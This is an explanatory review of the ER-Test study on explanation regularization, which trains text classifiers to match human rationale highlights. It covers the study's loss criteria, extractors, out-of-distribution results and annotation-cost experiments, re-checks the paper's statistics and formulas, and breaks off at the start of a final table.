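# ER-Test: does training language models to match human rationales improve generalization?

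## How explanation regularization works

Explanation regularization (ER) trains a language model on human explanations as well as correct answers. People highlight the words of an input that support its label, and an extra penalty during training pushes the model to rely on the same words. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) asked in *ER-TEST* whether this makes text classifiers work better on data unlike their training data.

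Explanation regularization addresses a weakness of training labels, which give the right answer but not the reason for it. A sentiment classifier, for example, learns from film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". If most training reviews that mention the director Christopher Nolan are favourable, the model can reduce its errors by treating "Nolan" as praise. Such a rule, called a shortcut, works on in-distribution (ID) test data, which come from the same source as the training data and contain the same correlation. It tends to fail on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different source or have been deliberately altered. High ID accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the task itself.

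ER supplies the reason for a label as a rationale. In a human rationale, each input word is coded 1 if people marked it as supporting the correct label and 0 otherwise. A machine rationale gives each token (a word or piece of a word) a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how much the token influenced the model's output. A method called a rationale extractor computes these scores, and a formula called an alignment criterion measures how far they are from the human rationale.

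### Earlier work and the three versions of the paper

The idea is older than today's language models. In *Modeling Annotators* (2008), Omar Zaidan and Jason Eisner trained classifiers on film reviews in which annotators had marked the passages that justified the label. Andrew Ross, Michael Hughes and Finale Doshi-Velez applied the approach to neural networks in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) by penalizing the model's sensitivity to features that a person had declared irrelevant. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), Brendan Kennedy and colleagues addressed classifiers that flagged almost any text containing words such as "Muslim" or "gay". They listed these words and trained the model to give them less importance. In *Interpretations Are Useful* (2020), Laura Rieger and colleagues penalized explanations that conflicted with prior knowledge, for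 instance when a skin cancer classifier relied on coloured patches next to the lesion.

Joshi and colleagues describe the results in this literature as mixed. Most came from in-distribution tests, though Ross, Kennedy, Rieger and their coauthors ran small-scale tests on out-of-distribution data. Because different groups used different alignment criteria on different tasks, it was hard to tell whether a good or bad result came from explanation regularization in general or from one way of doing it.

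ER-Test exists in three versions. Brihi Joshi, Aaron Chan, Ziyi Liu and Xiang Ren, all of the University of Southern California, presented the first in July 2022 at TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language processing. It compared five alignment criteria using a single extractor. The second version appeared in the Findings of the EMNLP conference in December 2022, with Shaoliang Nie, Maziar Sanjabi and Hamed Firooz of Meta AI as additional coauthors. It added a sixth criterion and two more extractors. A revised version from February 2023 reports results for every combination of the three extractors and six criteria.

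### One training step

The paper's running example is the sentence "Nolan is a great director", labeled "positive". If an annotator highlights only "great", the human rationale is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), with one token per word and the full stop left out.

The step begins with standard supervised training. The model assigns each class a probability for the input sentence, and the cross-entropy between those probabilities and the correct label is the task loss, L_task. ER-Test uses BigBird-Base, a transformer that accepts inputs of up to 4,096 tokens.

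The extractor then gives each token a raw score for its influence on the model's output for the correct class, even if the model predicted a different class. For example, if the model wrongly predicts "negative", the scores still measure how each token affects the output for "positive", because the annotator highlighted words to explain that answer.

The next operation turns the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1. It multiplies each score by a scaling factor γ, which ER-Test sets to 100, and applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The scaling is useful because raw scores can be very small. Suppose the five raw scores are roughly (0.004, −0.014, −0.022, 0, −0.004). Without scaling, the sigmoid would turn all of them into values between 0.49 and 0.51, and the machine rationale would hardly distinguish one word from another. With scaling, they become (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4),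 and the director's name has the highest score.

Earlier ER work left γ at 1 by default, but its value matters. In Joshi and colleagues' tests on SST, a dataset of short film reviews, training with mean squared error as the criterion reduced the ER loss by 0.69% at γ = 1 and by 18.35% at γ = 100. With mean absolute error, the reductions were 0.04% and 1.29%. Setting γ to 1,000 did worse than 100 for four of the five criteria tested, probably because the sigmoid is nearly flat at its extremes, so scores close to 0 or 1 barely respond to training. Some of the mixed results in earlier work may therefore come from models whose rationales never moved much towards the human ones.

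The alignment criterion, written Φ, now compares the machine rationale m with the human rationale h. The result is the ER loss, L_ER = Φ(m, h), and the total loss is

L = L_task + λ·L_ER

where λ, the ER strength, sets how much the explanation counts relative to the label. The optimizer adjusts the model's weights to reduce L, and the cycle repeats with the next batch of examples. Setting λ = 0 gives the No-ER baseline, a model trained on task labels alone. The main experiments use λ = 1. Rationales play a part only in training, and the finished classifier needs nothing but the text.

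Joshi and colleagues chose the values of λ and γ that reduced the ER loss the most. Tuning on OOD accuracy would have defeated the purpose of an OOD test, and ID accuracy hardly varied with the ER strength. They also took accuracy gains seriously only if the ER loss fell. Without that fall, they considered a slight gain "likely a mirage caused by lucky random seeds".

The sigmoid turns a raw score of 0, which means that a word has no influence, into 0.5. To bring an unmarked word's score close to 0, training therefore has to make its raw score negative. If the extractor produces signed scores, the word must then count against the correct label, which is a stronger requirement than having the model ignore it.

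### The three extractors

Input*Gradient (IxG) multiplies the numbers that represent a token inside the model by the gradient of the model's output with respect to those numbers, which measures how much the output would change if they changed slightly. IxG needs no extra trained component and relatively little compute, but the ER loss then contains a gradient, so the optimizer has to differentiate twice. IxG was the only extractor in the workshop version.

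The second extractor, Attention, takes its scores from the attention weights, which control how much information a transformer passes from one token to another. These weights are available as soon as the model has read the input. Researchers disagree about whether they count as an explanation, a question Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter took up in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* (2019). Attention weights are also never negative, so if they go through the sigmoid scaling described above without any other adjustment, no token can score below 0.5.

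UNIREX is a learned extractor, meaning that it trains a model to produce the rationales. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) aims for good task performance and for rationales that are both faithful, meaning that they reflect the model's actual behaviour, and plausible, meaning that they convince people. Optimizing for faithfulness takes a lot of computation, and the revised version of ER-Test trains its UNIREX extractors only for plausibility and task performance. This weakens the link between the rationale and the model's behaviour, which ER depends on, because an extractor trained mainly to resemble human highlights could learn to produce them while the classifier goes on using other words.

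### The six alignment criteria

The formulas below follow the proceedings version. In them, n is the number of tokens, h_t is the human mark for token t (0 or 1), m_t is the machine score for token t, and Σ sums over all tokens unless stated otherwise.

- Mean absolute error (MAE): (1/n) Σ |m_t − h_t|. Every token's score feels an equally strong pull towards its target, however near or far it is. Rieger's group used this criterion.
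- Mean squared error (MSE): (1/n) Σ (m_t − h_t)². Large gaps dominate, and the pull weakens as a score approaches its target. Ross's and Kennedy's groups used it.
- Huber loss: ½·MSE when MAE is below a threshold δ, and δ(MAE − ½δ) otherwise. The statistician Peter Huber designed the original to limit the effect of outliers. No one had tried it for ER before, and ER-Test uses δ = 1.
- Binary cross-entropy (BCE): −(1/n) Σ h_t log m_t. A low score on an important token is costly.
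- Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence): (1/n) Σ h_t log(h_t / m_t). It normally measures how far one probability distribution is from another.
- Order loss: Σ (min(m_t / M − 1, 0))², summed over the important tokens only, where M is the highest score of any unimportant token. Quzhe Huang and colleagues introduced it in *Exploring Distantly-Labeled Rationales in Neural Network Models* (2021).

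Order is much less strict than the others, requiring only that every important token score higher than every unimportant one, by any margin. Joshi and colleagues consider this useful when human rationales are noisy, because the model does not have to raise a wrongly marked word's score all the way to 1.

In the example, the machine scores (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4) differ from the human rationale (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) by 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. These gaps add up to 1.8, so MAE is 1.8/5 = 0.36. Their squares add up to 0.82, so MSE is 0.82/5 = 0.164. For Order, the highest score among the unimportant words is 0.6, for "Nolan", so the loss is (0.5/0.6 − 1)², or about 0.028. Suppose training then raises the score for "great" from 0.5 to 0.7 and leaves the other scores unchanged.

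| Criterion | Loss with "great" at 0.5 | Loss with "great" at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.360 | 0.320 |
| MSE | 0.164 | 0.132 |
| Huber (δ = 1) | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| BCE | 0.139 | 0.071 |
| KL divergence | 0.139 | 0.071 |
| Order | 0.028 | 0 |

Order has dropped to zero because "great" now outscores "Nolan", so it no longer affects training on this sentence, even though "Nolan" still scores 0.6. MAE has barely changed. Four words still score too high and one too low, so training with MAE would continue to adjust all five scores. Someone who wants to remove the shortcut entirely would prefer MAE, but someone who doubts that "great" is the only word that matters might prefer Order.

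### What the printed formulas imply

Huber is always half of MSE, as both columns of the table show. Sigmoid scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, so their average gap from human marks of 0 or 1 is always below the threshold δ = 1, and the second branch of the Huber formula never applies. Applying the threshold to each token separately, as the standard function in the PyTorch library does, gives the same result. Training with Huber at λ = 1 is therefore the same as training with MSE at λ = 0.5, so ER-Test compares at most five distinct criteria.

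In the workshop version, Joshi and colleagues printed the formulas without the factor 1/n, so the gaps are summed instead of averaged. In the example, the total gap of 1.8 exceeds the threshold, and Huber comes to 1.3, whereas half of MSE would be 0.41. The accuracy figures for IxG with Huber are identical in the workshop and proceedings versions, so the experiment did not change with the printed formula.

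As printed, BCE and KL divergence are also identical. Where h_t is 0, both terms are 0, by the convention that 0·log 0 is 0. Where h_t is 1, both equal −log m_t. So only "great" affects the loss in the example, and a model could reach zero loss by giving every word a score of 1. The usual definition of BCE has a second term, (1 − h_t) log(1 − m_t), which penalizes high scores on unimportant words. With that term, the first loss in the example would be 0.49 instead of 0.139.

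The reported results for the two criteria differ. On natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the IxG model scored 79.07 on ID data and 53.68 on OOD data with BCE, but 73.68 and 46.57 with KL divergence. These are macro F1 scores, which average performance over the classes and have a maximum of 100. Two models trained with the same loss, data and random seeds should end up almost the same, so the code must have computed at least one of the criteria differently from the formula in the paper.

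The instructions that Joshi and colleagues published with their code include an example command for ER that splits the explanation loss in two, applying BCE to important tokens and absolute error to unimportant ones, each with a weight of 0.5. The single Φ in the paper has no such split. The command does not establish which settings produced the published tables, but it does show that the software could penalize high scores on unimportant words even when the loss was labeled BCE. Anyone reimplementing the method would be safer treating "BCE" and "KL divergence" in the results as names of code settings than as the formulas printed beside them.

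## The three tests and what they showed

Joshi and colleagues tested generalization on unseen datasets, contrast sets and functional tests, without training the classifier further on any of the new data.

### What each test measures

An unseen-dataset test runs the classifier on another dataset for the same task. For example, a model trained to classify sentiment in film reviews may be tested on a tweet praising an airline. The metric is accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for NLI.

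Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). People make small edits to existing test examples, usually so that the correct label changes. For example, "Nolan is a great director" becomes "Nolan is an awful director". The metric, contrast consistency, is the percentage of examples for which the model gets the original and all its edited versions right. A model that treats the word "Nolan" as praise would call both sentences positive, giving it 50% accuracy on the pair but zero consistency.

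Functional tests use artificial sentences, which people generate from templates to check one ability at a time. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues developed the approach in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). ER-Test has four groups:

- Vocabulary: "Nolan is a very good director" should still count as positive.
- Robustness: so should "Nloan is a great director", despite the typo.
- Logic: "Nolan is not a great director" should become negative.
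- Entity: "Rajeev is a great director" should stay positive.

Each test measures the failure rate, the percentage of items the model gets wrong. Because some tests are much harder than others, Joshi and colleagues rescaled the failure rates on each test to a common range before averaging them. The averages therefore don't show the size of the original differences, and a half-point gap on an easy test can count as much as a forty-point gap on a hard one.

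### Data and training

The sentiment models trained on SST's short film reviews. The unseen datasets were Amazon (product reviews), Yelp (restaurant reviews) and Movies (much longer film reviews). The NLI models trained on e-SNLI, which contains pairs of sentences about photographs, with words highlighted by humans. In a typical pair, the first sentence is about a family enjoying the waves at their feet, and it implies the second, that the family is at the beach. The unseen dataset was MNLI, which draws on many kinds of writing and speech.

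The contrast sets came from IMDb film reviews and from LIT, a set of altered NLI examples. The functional tests used sentences about air travel for sentiment analysis and a suite from the AllenNLP software library for NLI.

Every training example in this comparison had a human rationale. Joshi and colleagues trained each BigBird-Base model three times with different random seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation. Training stopped early if the total loss on held-out data did not improve for ten passes through the training set. That total includes the ER loss, which the baseline lacks, so ER could also affect how long a model trained.

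ER-Test used a one-sided Welch t-test to judge whether a gain was significant. This test compares two means without assuming that the two groups vary equally. The p-value is the probability of a gain at least as large as the one observed if ER made no difference, and values below 0.05 counted as significant. Because the test is one-sided, it cannot show whether ER made performance significantly worse.

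### Results on unseen datasets

The table gives accuracy for the four sentiment datasets and macro F1 for the two NLI datasets. The criteria names refer to the code settings.

| Model | SST (ID) | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI (ID) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-ER | 94.22 | 90.72 | 92.07 | 89.83 | 76.18 | 46.15 |
| IxG+MAE | 94.11 | 92.02 | 94.55 | 95.50 | 78.77 | 52.41 |
| IxG+MSE | 94.29 | 90.58 | 92.17 | 90.00 | 78.98 | 54.23 |
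| IxG+Huber | 94.19 | 90.43 | 92.38 | 91.83 | 78.99 | 53.97 |
| IxG+BCE | 94.15 | 90.70 | 91.82 | 92.00 | 79.07 | 53.68 |
| IxG+KL divergence | 94.62 | 91.63 | 93.55 | 93.00 | 73.68 | 46.57 |
| IxG+Order | 94.37 | 89.47 | 87.95 | 84.50 | 79.11 | 55.26 |
| Attention+MAE | 93.89 | 92.18 | 94.75 | 96.17 | 76.94 | 50.26 |
| UNIREX+MAE | 94.65 | 90.15 | 92.07 | 94.50 | 73.28 | 44.23 |

On SST, every IxG model is within half a point of the baseline. On the unseen sentiment datasets, IxG+MAE gains 1.30 points on Amazon, 2.48 on Yelp and 5.67 on Movies. Most other IxG criteria improve performance much less. MSE hardly differs from the baseline, and Order loses more than four points on Yelp and more than five on Movies.

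The ranking is very different on MNLI. Order is the worst IxG criterion on Movies but the best on MNLI, where MAE comes fifth of six. In-distribution scores would not help in choosing a criterion, because the five best IxG criteria on e-SNLI are within 0.34 points of one another.

Attention gives the steadiest results on sentiment. It beats the baseline on all three unseen datasets whichever criterion it is paired with, and its scores on Movies range from 94.83 to 96.67. On MNLI it is weaker than IxG, and its best score is 51.28. UNIREX often lowers performance. All six UNIREX models fall below the baseline on Amazon and on e-SNLI, and UNIREX+BCE drops to 74.67 on Movies, with a standard deviation of 14.49. Joshi and colleagues suspect this is because they did not optimize UNIREX for faithfulness.

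### Contrast sets and functional tests

Consistency measures how often a model gets an original example and all its edited variants right. On the IMDb contrast set, it rises from 73.90 for No-ER to 81.48 for IxG+MAE. On LIT, which tests NLI, it rises only from 16.84 to 17.48, although accuracy on the edited examples rises from 43.73 to 52.02.

In the proceedings version, Joshi and colleagues instead measured how far accuracy dropped between the original and edited examples. By that measure, IxG+MAE also looked good on NLI, where it reduced the drop from 2.42 points to 0.39. But consistency is more informative, because a model can have a small drop by scoring about equally badly on both sets, without handling the edits correctly.

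In the LIT results, the accuracies on the original examples are also identical to the macro F1 scores on MNLI, including the standard deviations, for No-ER and five of the six IxG models. ER-Test doesn't explain this. Two different metrics are unlikely to agree to two decimal places six times by chance, so at least one column probably has the wrong label or the wrong numbers.

On the functional tests, Joshi and colleagues report that IxG has a significantly lower average failure rate than the baseline with every criterion except Huber. The Order criterion does best. Results for Attention are mixed, and UNIREX fails more often than the baseline.

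IxG+MAE had a lower unscaled failure rate than the No-ER baseline on some kinds of items and a higher one on others. On sentiment items in which a negation makes a negative statement positive, it failed 37.47% of the time, against 59.73% for No-ER. On NLI items with a negated second sentence, the rate fell from 50.88% to 9.77%, though it varied widely between seeds. On NLI items that swap a word for its opposite, IxG+MAE failed more often than the baseline (84.55% against 71.66%). When the first sentence was negated, the baseline and all the IxG models failed more than 90% of the time.

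The entity tests most directly measure reliance on shortcuts such as "Nolan". Without ER, changing a name in a sentiment sentence caused a failure only 0.70% of the time, which left almost no room for improvement. The IxG models did slightly worse (0.81% to 1.91%). On NLI, the baseline failed 77.21% of the items that replace an entity, and the IxG models failed between 79.91% and 96.40%. The baseline's standard deviation of 39.57 makes that comparison very uncertain, but there is no sign that ER made models less dependent on names.

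### Entity recognition and hate speech

Joshi and colleagues also ran smaller experiments on two other tasks, using only IxG. In named entity recognition, a model labels the words that name people, places or organizations. They trained models on Reuters news and tested them out-of-distribution on OntoNotes, a mix of news, telephone conversations and websites. MAE was again the best criterion. It raised the score from 77.24 to 78.34 in-distribution and from 20.78 to 21.73 out-of-distribution, so the gain was no larger out-of-distribution. BCE lowered the in-distribution score by almost 13 points.

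For hate speech, the models trained on posts from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum. The tests used HatEval, a collection of tweets, and posts from the social network Gab. The rationales came from a list of words for social groups. Any word on the list counted as unimportant and every other word as important. To measure bias, Joshi and colleagues used the false positive rate difference:

FPRD = Σ_z |FPR_z − FPR_overall|

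Here FPR_z is the rate at which the model wrongly flags harmless texts that mention group z, and FPR_overall is the same rate for all harmless texts. A lower total means less bias.

| Model | Stormfront (ID) | HatEval | Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-ER | 1.11 | 1.64 | 1.09 |
| IxG+MAE | 1.39 | 1.80 | 1.43 |
| IxG+MSE | 2.18 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
| IxG+Huber | 1.90 | 2.11 | 1.84 |
| IxG+BCE | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.36 |
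| IxG+Order | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.59 |

Only Order reduced bias. Every other criterion increased it on all three datasets, although the rationales were meant to make models ignore group names. One likely reason is that these rationales mark nearly every word as important. In a sentence of twenty words with one group name, MAE mostly pushes up the other nineteen scores, while Order only requires the group name to rank below them. Order also raised accuracy on Gab from 89.43 to 92.84, but no criterion improved accuracy significantly on HatEval.

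### How strong is the evidence?

Joshi and colleagues summarize their findings as little effect in-distribution and large gains out-of-distribution. The SST results are consistent with little in-distribution effect, but the e-SNLI results are not. On e-SNLI, five of the six IxG criteria gain between 2.6 and 2.9 points, more than IxG+MAE gains on Amazon or Yelp. In the workshop version, Joshi and colleagues wrote that ER did better than the baseline on e-SNLI and marked Order's gain as significant. In the proceedings version, they described the same scores as about equal to the baseline, and in the revised version, they wrote that no ER model was significantly better in-distribution.

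The printed means and standard deviations are enough to repeat the Welch tests. The results differ from the published account:

| Comparison with No-ER | No-ER | ER model | Gain | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, IxG+MAE | 90.72 ± 1.36 | 92.02 ± 0.25 | 1.30 | 0.12 |
| Yelp, IxG+MAE | 92.07 ± 2.66 | 94.55 ± 0.30 | 2.48 | 0.12 |
| Movies, IxG+MAE | 89.83 ± 6.79 | 95.50 ± 1.32 | 5.67 | 0.14 |
| IMDb consistency, IxG+MAE | 73.90 ± 4.64 | 81.48 ± 1.86 | 7.58 | 0.045 |
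| e-SNLI (ID), IxG+MAE | 76.18 ± 1.28 | 78.77 ± 1.01 | 2.59 | 0.03 |
| MNLI, IxG+MAE | 46.15 ± 4.38 | 52.41 ± 4.50 | 6.26 | 0.08 |
| MNLI, IxG+Order | 46.15 ± 4.38 | 55.26 ± 3.56 | 9.11 | 0.03 |

None of the 18 combinations of extractor and criterion reaches p < 0.05 on Amazon, Yelp or Movies, although the workshop version marks the MAE gains on Yelp and Movies as significant. IxG reaches significance on e-SNLI with every criterion except KL divergence, and on MNLI with MSE, Huber, BCE and Order. The statistical support for ER is therefore strongest on NLI, including in-distribution, and weakest on the unseen sentiment datasets.

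With only three seeds, the tests had little chance of detecting a real gain on Movies. The baseline varies so much there that even a model with the same score on every seed would have to beat it by 11.4 points for the tests to detect the gain, which would require an accuracy above 100%. A single weak run probably explains much of this spread. The Movies averages fit a test set of 200 reviews, where each review counts for half a point. If the test set is that size, the baseline's three scores must have been either 82, 93.5 and 94 or 83.5, 89 and 97. Without the weakest run, its average would be 93.75 or 93, within 2.5 points of IxG+MAE.

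The number of comparisons is another problem. With eighteen ER models tested on six datasets, there are 108 tests, so a threshold of 0.05 would produce about five false positives if ER had no effect. Joshi and colleagues report no correction. The nine significant results on NLI are also not independent, because they all rely on the same three baseline models. If those baselines happened to perform poorly, every ER model would look better than it was.

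Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, ran a similar sentiment experiment with 15 seeds, also training BigBird on SST with MAE. On Movies, macro F1 was 91.01 for the baseline and 91.11 with IxG, so the gain of more than five points almost disappeared. Attention did better, gaining 2.09 points on Movies and 0.68 on Yelp. They found that badly performing runs exaggerated the average improvement, and suggested that one merit of ER is that it makes such runs less common. That could be useful to someone who can train only one model, but it is a different benefit from making a typical model more accurate.

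The NLI gains have a different weakness, a very low baseline. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on SNLI, the dataset that e-SNLI extends with explanations. BERT-base, a pretrained transformer, scored 90.4% on SNLI and 75.5% on MNLI. Even their weakest model on MNLI, a recurrent network without a pretrained language model, scored 86.1% and 55.7%. The No-ER model in ER-Test scored 76.18 and 46.15, and the best ER model reached only 55.26 on MNLI.

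These figures are accuracies, while ER-Test uses macro F1. But the classes in both datasets are close to balanced, so the difference in metric is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 30 points on MNLI. The baseline seems to have trained poorly. ER may have partly compensated for this, and a properly trained model might gain much less from it.

### Why might MAE do well on sentiment?

MAE has the highest average in seven of the nine combinations of extractor and unseen sentiment dataset. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to how strict each criterion is. They argue that a model needs some freedom to score words with the same human mark differently, because those words are not all equally important. They consider Order too lenient and think most of the other criteria penalize departures from the human marks too heavily, while MAE strikes the best balance. Their list of overly strict criteria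 also includes MAE, presumably a mistake for MSE.

The arithmetic does not support this explanation. The gap between a machine score and a human mark is always below 1, and squaring such a number makes it smaller. A gap of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the loss under MAE but only 0.09 under MSE. MAE also has a larger gradient whenever the gap is below 0.5, so it is less tolerant of small gaps than MSE.

MAE is also worse at representing degrees of importance. Suppose annotators mark a word as important in 60% of similar sentences, and the model gives it the same score each time. The average squared error is lowest when that score is 0.6, which reflects the mixed evidence, whereas the average absolute error is lowest when it is 1. MAE thus pushes the model towards the all-or-nothing scores that Joshi and colleagues blame for failures on OOD data.

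A more plausible advantage of MAE is that a few badly mismatched words do not dominate the loss, which could help if some highlights are wrong. The lead may also be partly due to chance. Huber and MSE are the same loss at different strengths, yet with UNIREX they score 88.67 and 82.50 on Movies, a larger gap than the one between IxG+MAE and the baseline.

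## How many human rationales are needed, and of what kind

In the main comparison, people had highlighted every training example individually, which is more annotation than most projects could collect. Joshi and colleagues ran three further experiments on sentiment analysis to look for less laborious ways to supply rationales. They replaced the highlights with a word list, highlighted only part of the training set, and compared time spent highlighting with time spent labelling new examples. Unless otherwise stated, the results below are for IxG+MAE.

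### Word lists instead of highlights

Instance-level rationales are highlights that people make separately for each example. Task-level rationales come from one list of words and phrases for the whole task. Any token on the list gets a 1, and every other token gets a 0. Joshi and colleagues merged two sentiment lexicons, AFINN and SenticNet, into a list of about 170,000 words and phrases. Of the SST training examples, 6,441 (93%) contained at least one entry from the list. The remaining 7% had no rationale and contributed only to the task loss.

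A word list marks words regardless of context, so it would mark "great" in both "Nolan is a great director" and "a great deal of this film is dull", though a person probably wouldn't mark the second. Joshi and colleagues still expect lists to have an advantage on unseen datasets, because lists contain general sentiment vocabulary, while individual highlights include details specific to SST's film reviews.

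| Source of rationales | Amazon | Yelp | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (No-ER) | 90.72 | 92.07 | 89.83 |
| Highlights, all examples | 92.02 | 94.55 | 95.50 |
| Highlights, 93% of examples | 91.28 | 93.28 | 94.83 |
| Word list, 93% of examples | 92.02 | 94.10 | 95.83 |

The third row comes from the proceedings version, in which Joshi and colleagues withheld highlights from the 7% of examples that the word list did not cover. They describe the same restriction in the revised version, but the highlight scores there come from the main experiment, which did not have it. The fair comparison is therefore between the last two rows, where the word list scores 0.74 to 1.00 points higher. Scores with highlights fell by about as much when 7% of the highlights were missing, so the difference may well be noise. None of the word list's gains over No-ER is significant in a Welch test on the published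 means.

Joshi and colleagues drew opposite conclusions from the IMDb contrast set in the two versions of their paper. In the proceedings version, they judged the models by how much accuracy dropped from the original reviews to the edited ones. The drop was 1.64 points with the word list and 1.30 with highlights, so they concluded that word lists did poorly. But both models got 89.82% of the edited reviews right, and the word-list model had the larger drop only because it did slightly better on the originals. With Huber as the criterion, the word list had the smaller drop.

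The revised version of ER-Test uses consistency, the more informative measure, on which the word list leads by 83.47 to 81.48. ER-Test recommends word lists as a cheap substitute for highlights, but a two-point lead across three seeds is weak evidence.

The revised contrast-set table also has errors. For IxG+Huber with the word list, it lists 90.64% accuracy on the original reviews, 89.82% on the edited reviews and 79.58% consistency. If each review has one edited version, these figures can't all be correct. At most 19.54% of the pairs (9.36% + 10.18%) could contain a mistake, so consistency would have to be at least 80.46%. The proceedings figure for the edited reviews, 88.52%, is compatible with the reported consistency.

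Word lists did slightly worse than highlights on the functional tests. In the proceedings version, the average failure rate was 12.22% with the list and 11.89% with highlights. The list did better on vocabulary (10.11% against 11.90%) and worse on robustness, logic and entities. Averaging the published failure rates for the No-ER baseline in the same way gives 11.94%, so neither kind of rationale made much difference by this measure. In the revised version, which rescales the failure rates, IxG+MAE beats the baseline when trained with highlights but not when trained with the list. Joshi and colleagues suspect that a general list makes the model do worse on sentences whose meaning depends on more than their sentiment words.

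### Highlighting only part of the training set

If no suitable word list exists, annotators can highlight some of the examples and leave the rest with labels only. Joshi and colleagues tried budgets of 5%, 15% and 50% of the SST training set, which has roughly 6,900 examples, and five ways of choosing them. All but the first rely on No-ER models that have already finished training:

- Random: every example has the same chance of selection.
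- Lowest confidence: the examples for which the No-ER model gives the correct label the lowest probability.
- Highest confidence: the examples for which it gives the correct label the highest probability.
- Lowest importance scores: for each example, take the top k′% of the scores in the machine rationale and average them, then choose the examples with the lowest averages. These tend to be texts in which no word stands out.
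- Highest importance scores: the same calculation, but choosing the highest averages.

The workshop version had only the first three. The proceedings version added the two importance-score methods. Choosing the lowest scores worked best overall.

| Share highlighted | Selection | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | IMDb consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 90.72 | 92.07 | 89.83 | 73.90 |
| 5% | Random | 91.57 | 93.36 | 92.39 | 76.05 |
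| 5% | Lowest importance | 92.42 | 94.28 | 96.50 | 81.56 |
| 15% | Random | 90.06 | 90.81 | 86.22 | 76.18 |
| 15% | Lowest importance | 91.15 | 94.00 | 95.33 | 80.87 |
| 50% | Random | 90.28 | 91.85 | 89.78 | 72.56 |
| 50% | Lowest importance | 90.60 | 92.72 | 93.50 | 77.05 |
| 100% | All | 92.02 | 94.55 | 95.50 | 81.48 |

With highlights on about 350 well-chosen training examples, the model does about as well as with highlights on the whole training set. At that budget, choosing the examples with the lowest importance scores beats choosing at random on all three unseen datasets (p < 0.05 in a Welch test on each). These p-values are not corrected for the number of methods and budgets that Joshi and colleagues tried.

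It is much harder to explain why highlighting 50% of the examples works worse than highlighting 5%. Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign that importance scores are not good enough for choosing which examples to highlight. But the same decline occurs with random selection, which does not use importance scores. A model trained with a random half of the examples highlighted does no better than one trained without rationales, yet highlighting the other half would apparently add almost six points on Movies.

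How the batches were filled may be part of the reason. The models trained on 32 examples at a time. With a 5% budget, about a fifth of randomly filled batches would contain no example with a rationale, so the ER loss could not be applied to them. Joshi and colleagues therefore changed the data loader, the code that fills the batches, so that at least a third of each batch had rationales. At 5%, an example with a rationale then comes up about ten times as often as one without. At 50%, a typical batch already has enough rationales, so little repetition is needed. The 5% and 50% models therefore differ in how often they see the examples with rationales as well as in how many rationales they have. A model trained with the same repetition but without the ER loss would show how much of the gain comes from repetition, but Joshi and colleagues did not train one.

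Joshi and colleagues also describe the losses differently across versions. In the workshop version, the task loss applies to the full dataset, and in the revised version it applies to every example in a batch. In the proceedings version, it applies only to examples without highlights, and highlighted examples get the ER loss instead. If the code worked that way, a 50% budget would remove half of the labels from training.

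The SST results fit this explanation. When Joshi and colleagues highlighted the 50% of examples with the lowest confidence, accuracy on SST itself fell to 87.07, whereas every model in the main comparison scored at least 93.81. A model that never learned from the labels of the harder half could easily score that low. The explanation would also account for why accuracy does not drop for the 100% model, since its scores come from the main experiment, where every example had both losses.

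On the functional tests, training with rationales for only some of the training examples did not beat No-ER on average, however Joshi and colleagues chose the examples. When they used the 5% of examples with the lowest importance scores, the model failed less often than No-ER on negative statements made positive by a negation (38.87% against 59.73%). It failed more often on positive statements made negative by a negation when neutral words came in between (48.07% against 32.20%). This looks more like a shift towards answering "positive" than an improvement in handling negation.

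### Highlighting compared with labelling

Highlights are worth collecting only if spending the same effort on labels wouldn't achieve more. Joshi and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled SST examples without rationales and considered three ways to use extra annotation time: labelling new examples, highlighting some of the original 1,000 with the correct label shown, or both labelling and highlighting new examples.

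To estimate how long each task takes, ER-Test had 178 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, annotate the same 200 examples, with three workers per example. The average times were 140.56 seconds for a label, 110.31 seconds for highlights given the label, and 263.10 seconds for both. ER-Test used these averages to calculate how many examples workers could annotate in each time budget, then drew that many from SST, rather than having anyone annotate for 24 or 48 hours.

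The number of examples is uncertain. In the revised version, 30 minutes is enough for 16 highlighted examples and 24 hours for 615 new labels, as the times above imply. In the proceedings version, one hour corresponds to 98 highlighted examples, 77 labels or 42 examples with both, but the times imply only about 33, 26 and 14 respectively for one worker.

The proceedings figures are three times as high, and each example had three workers, so the published times may be totals for all three. The pay partly supports this. Workers received $0.25 for a label, $0.30 for highlights and $0.35 for both, which is between $5 and $10 an hour at the published times, but Joshi and colleagues state that they paid at least $16 an hour. If each worker took a third of the published time, the hourly rates would be about $19 for a label, $29 for highlights and $14 for both.

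The results also suggest that annotators highlighted 98 examples an hour rather than 33. The models trained with 24 and 48 hours of highlighting have identical scores on the SST development set, the contrast set and the functional tests. At 98 an hour, annotators would finish the pool of 1,000 examples in about ten hours, so both models would be trained on the same highlights. At 33 an hour, they would have covered only 783 examples after 24 hours, and the two models should differ. The revised version lists 1,556 highlighted examples for 48 hours, which is more than the pool contains.

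Joshi and colleagues conclude that 30 minutes of highlighting gives about the same OOD performance as 24 hours of labelling. They present the results on unseen datasets as curves, but for the contrast set they give numbers. The table shows consistency:

| Extra annotation time | Labels | Highlights | Both |
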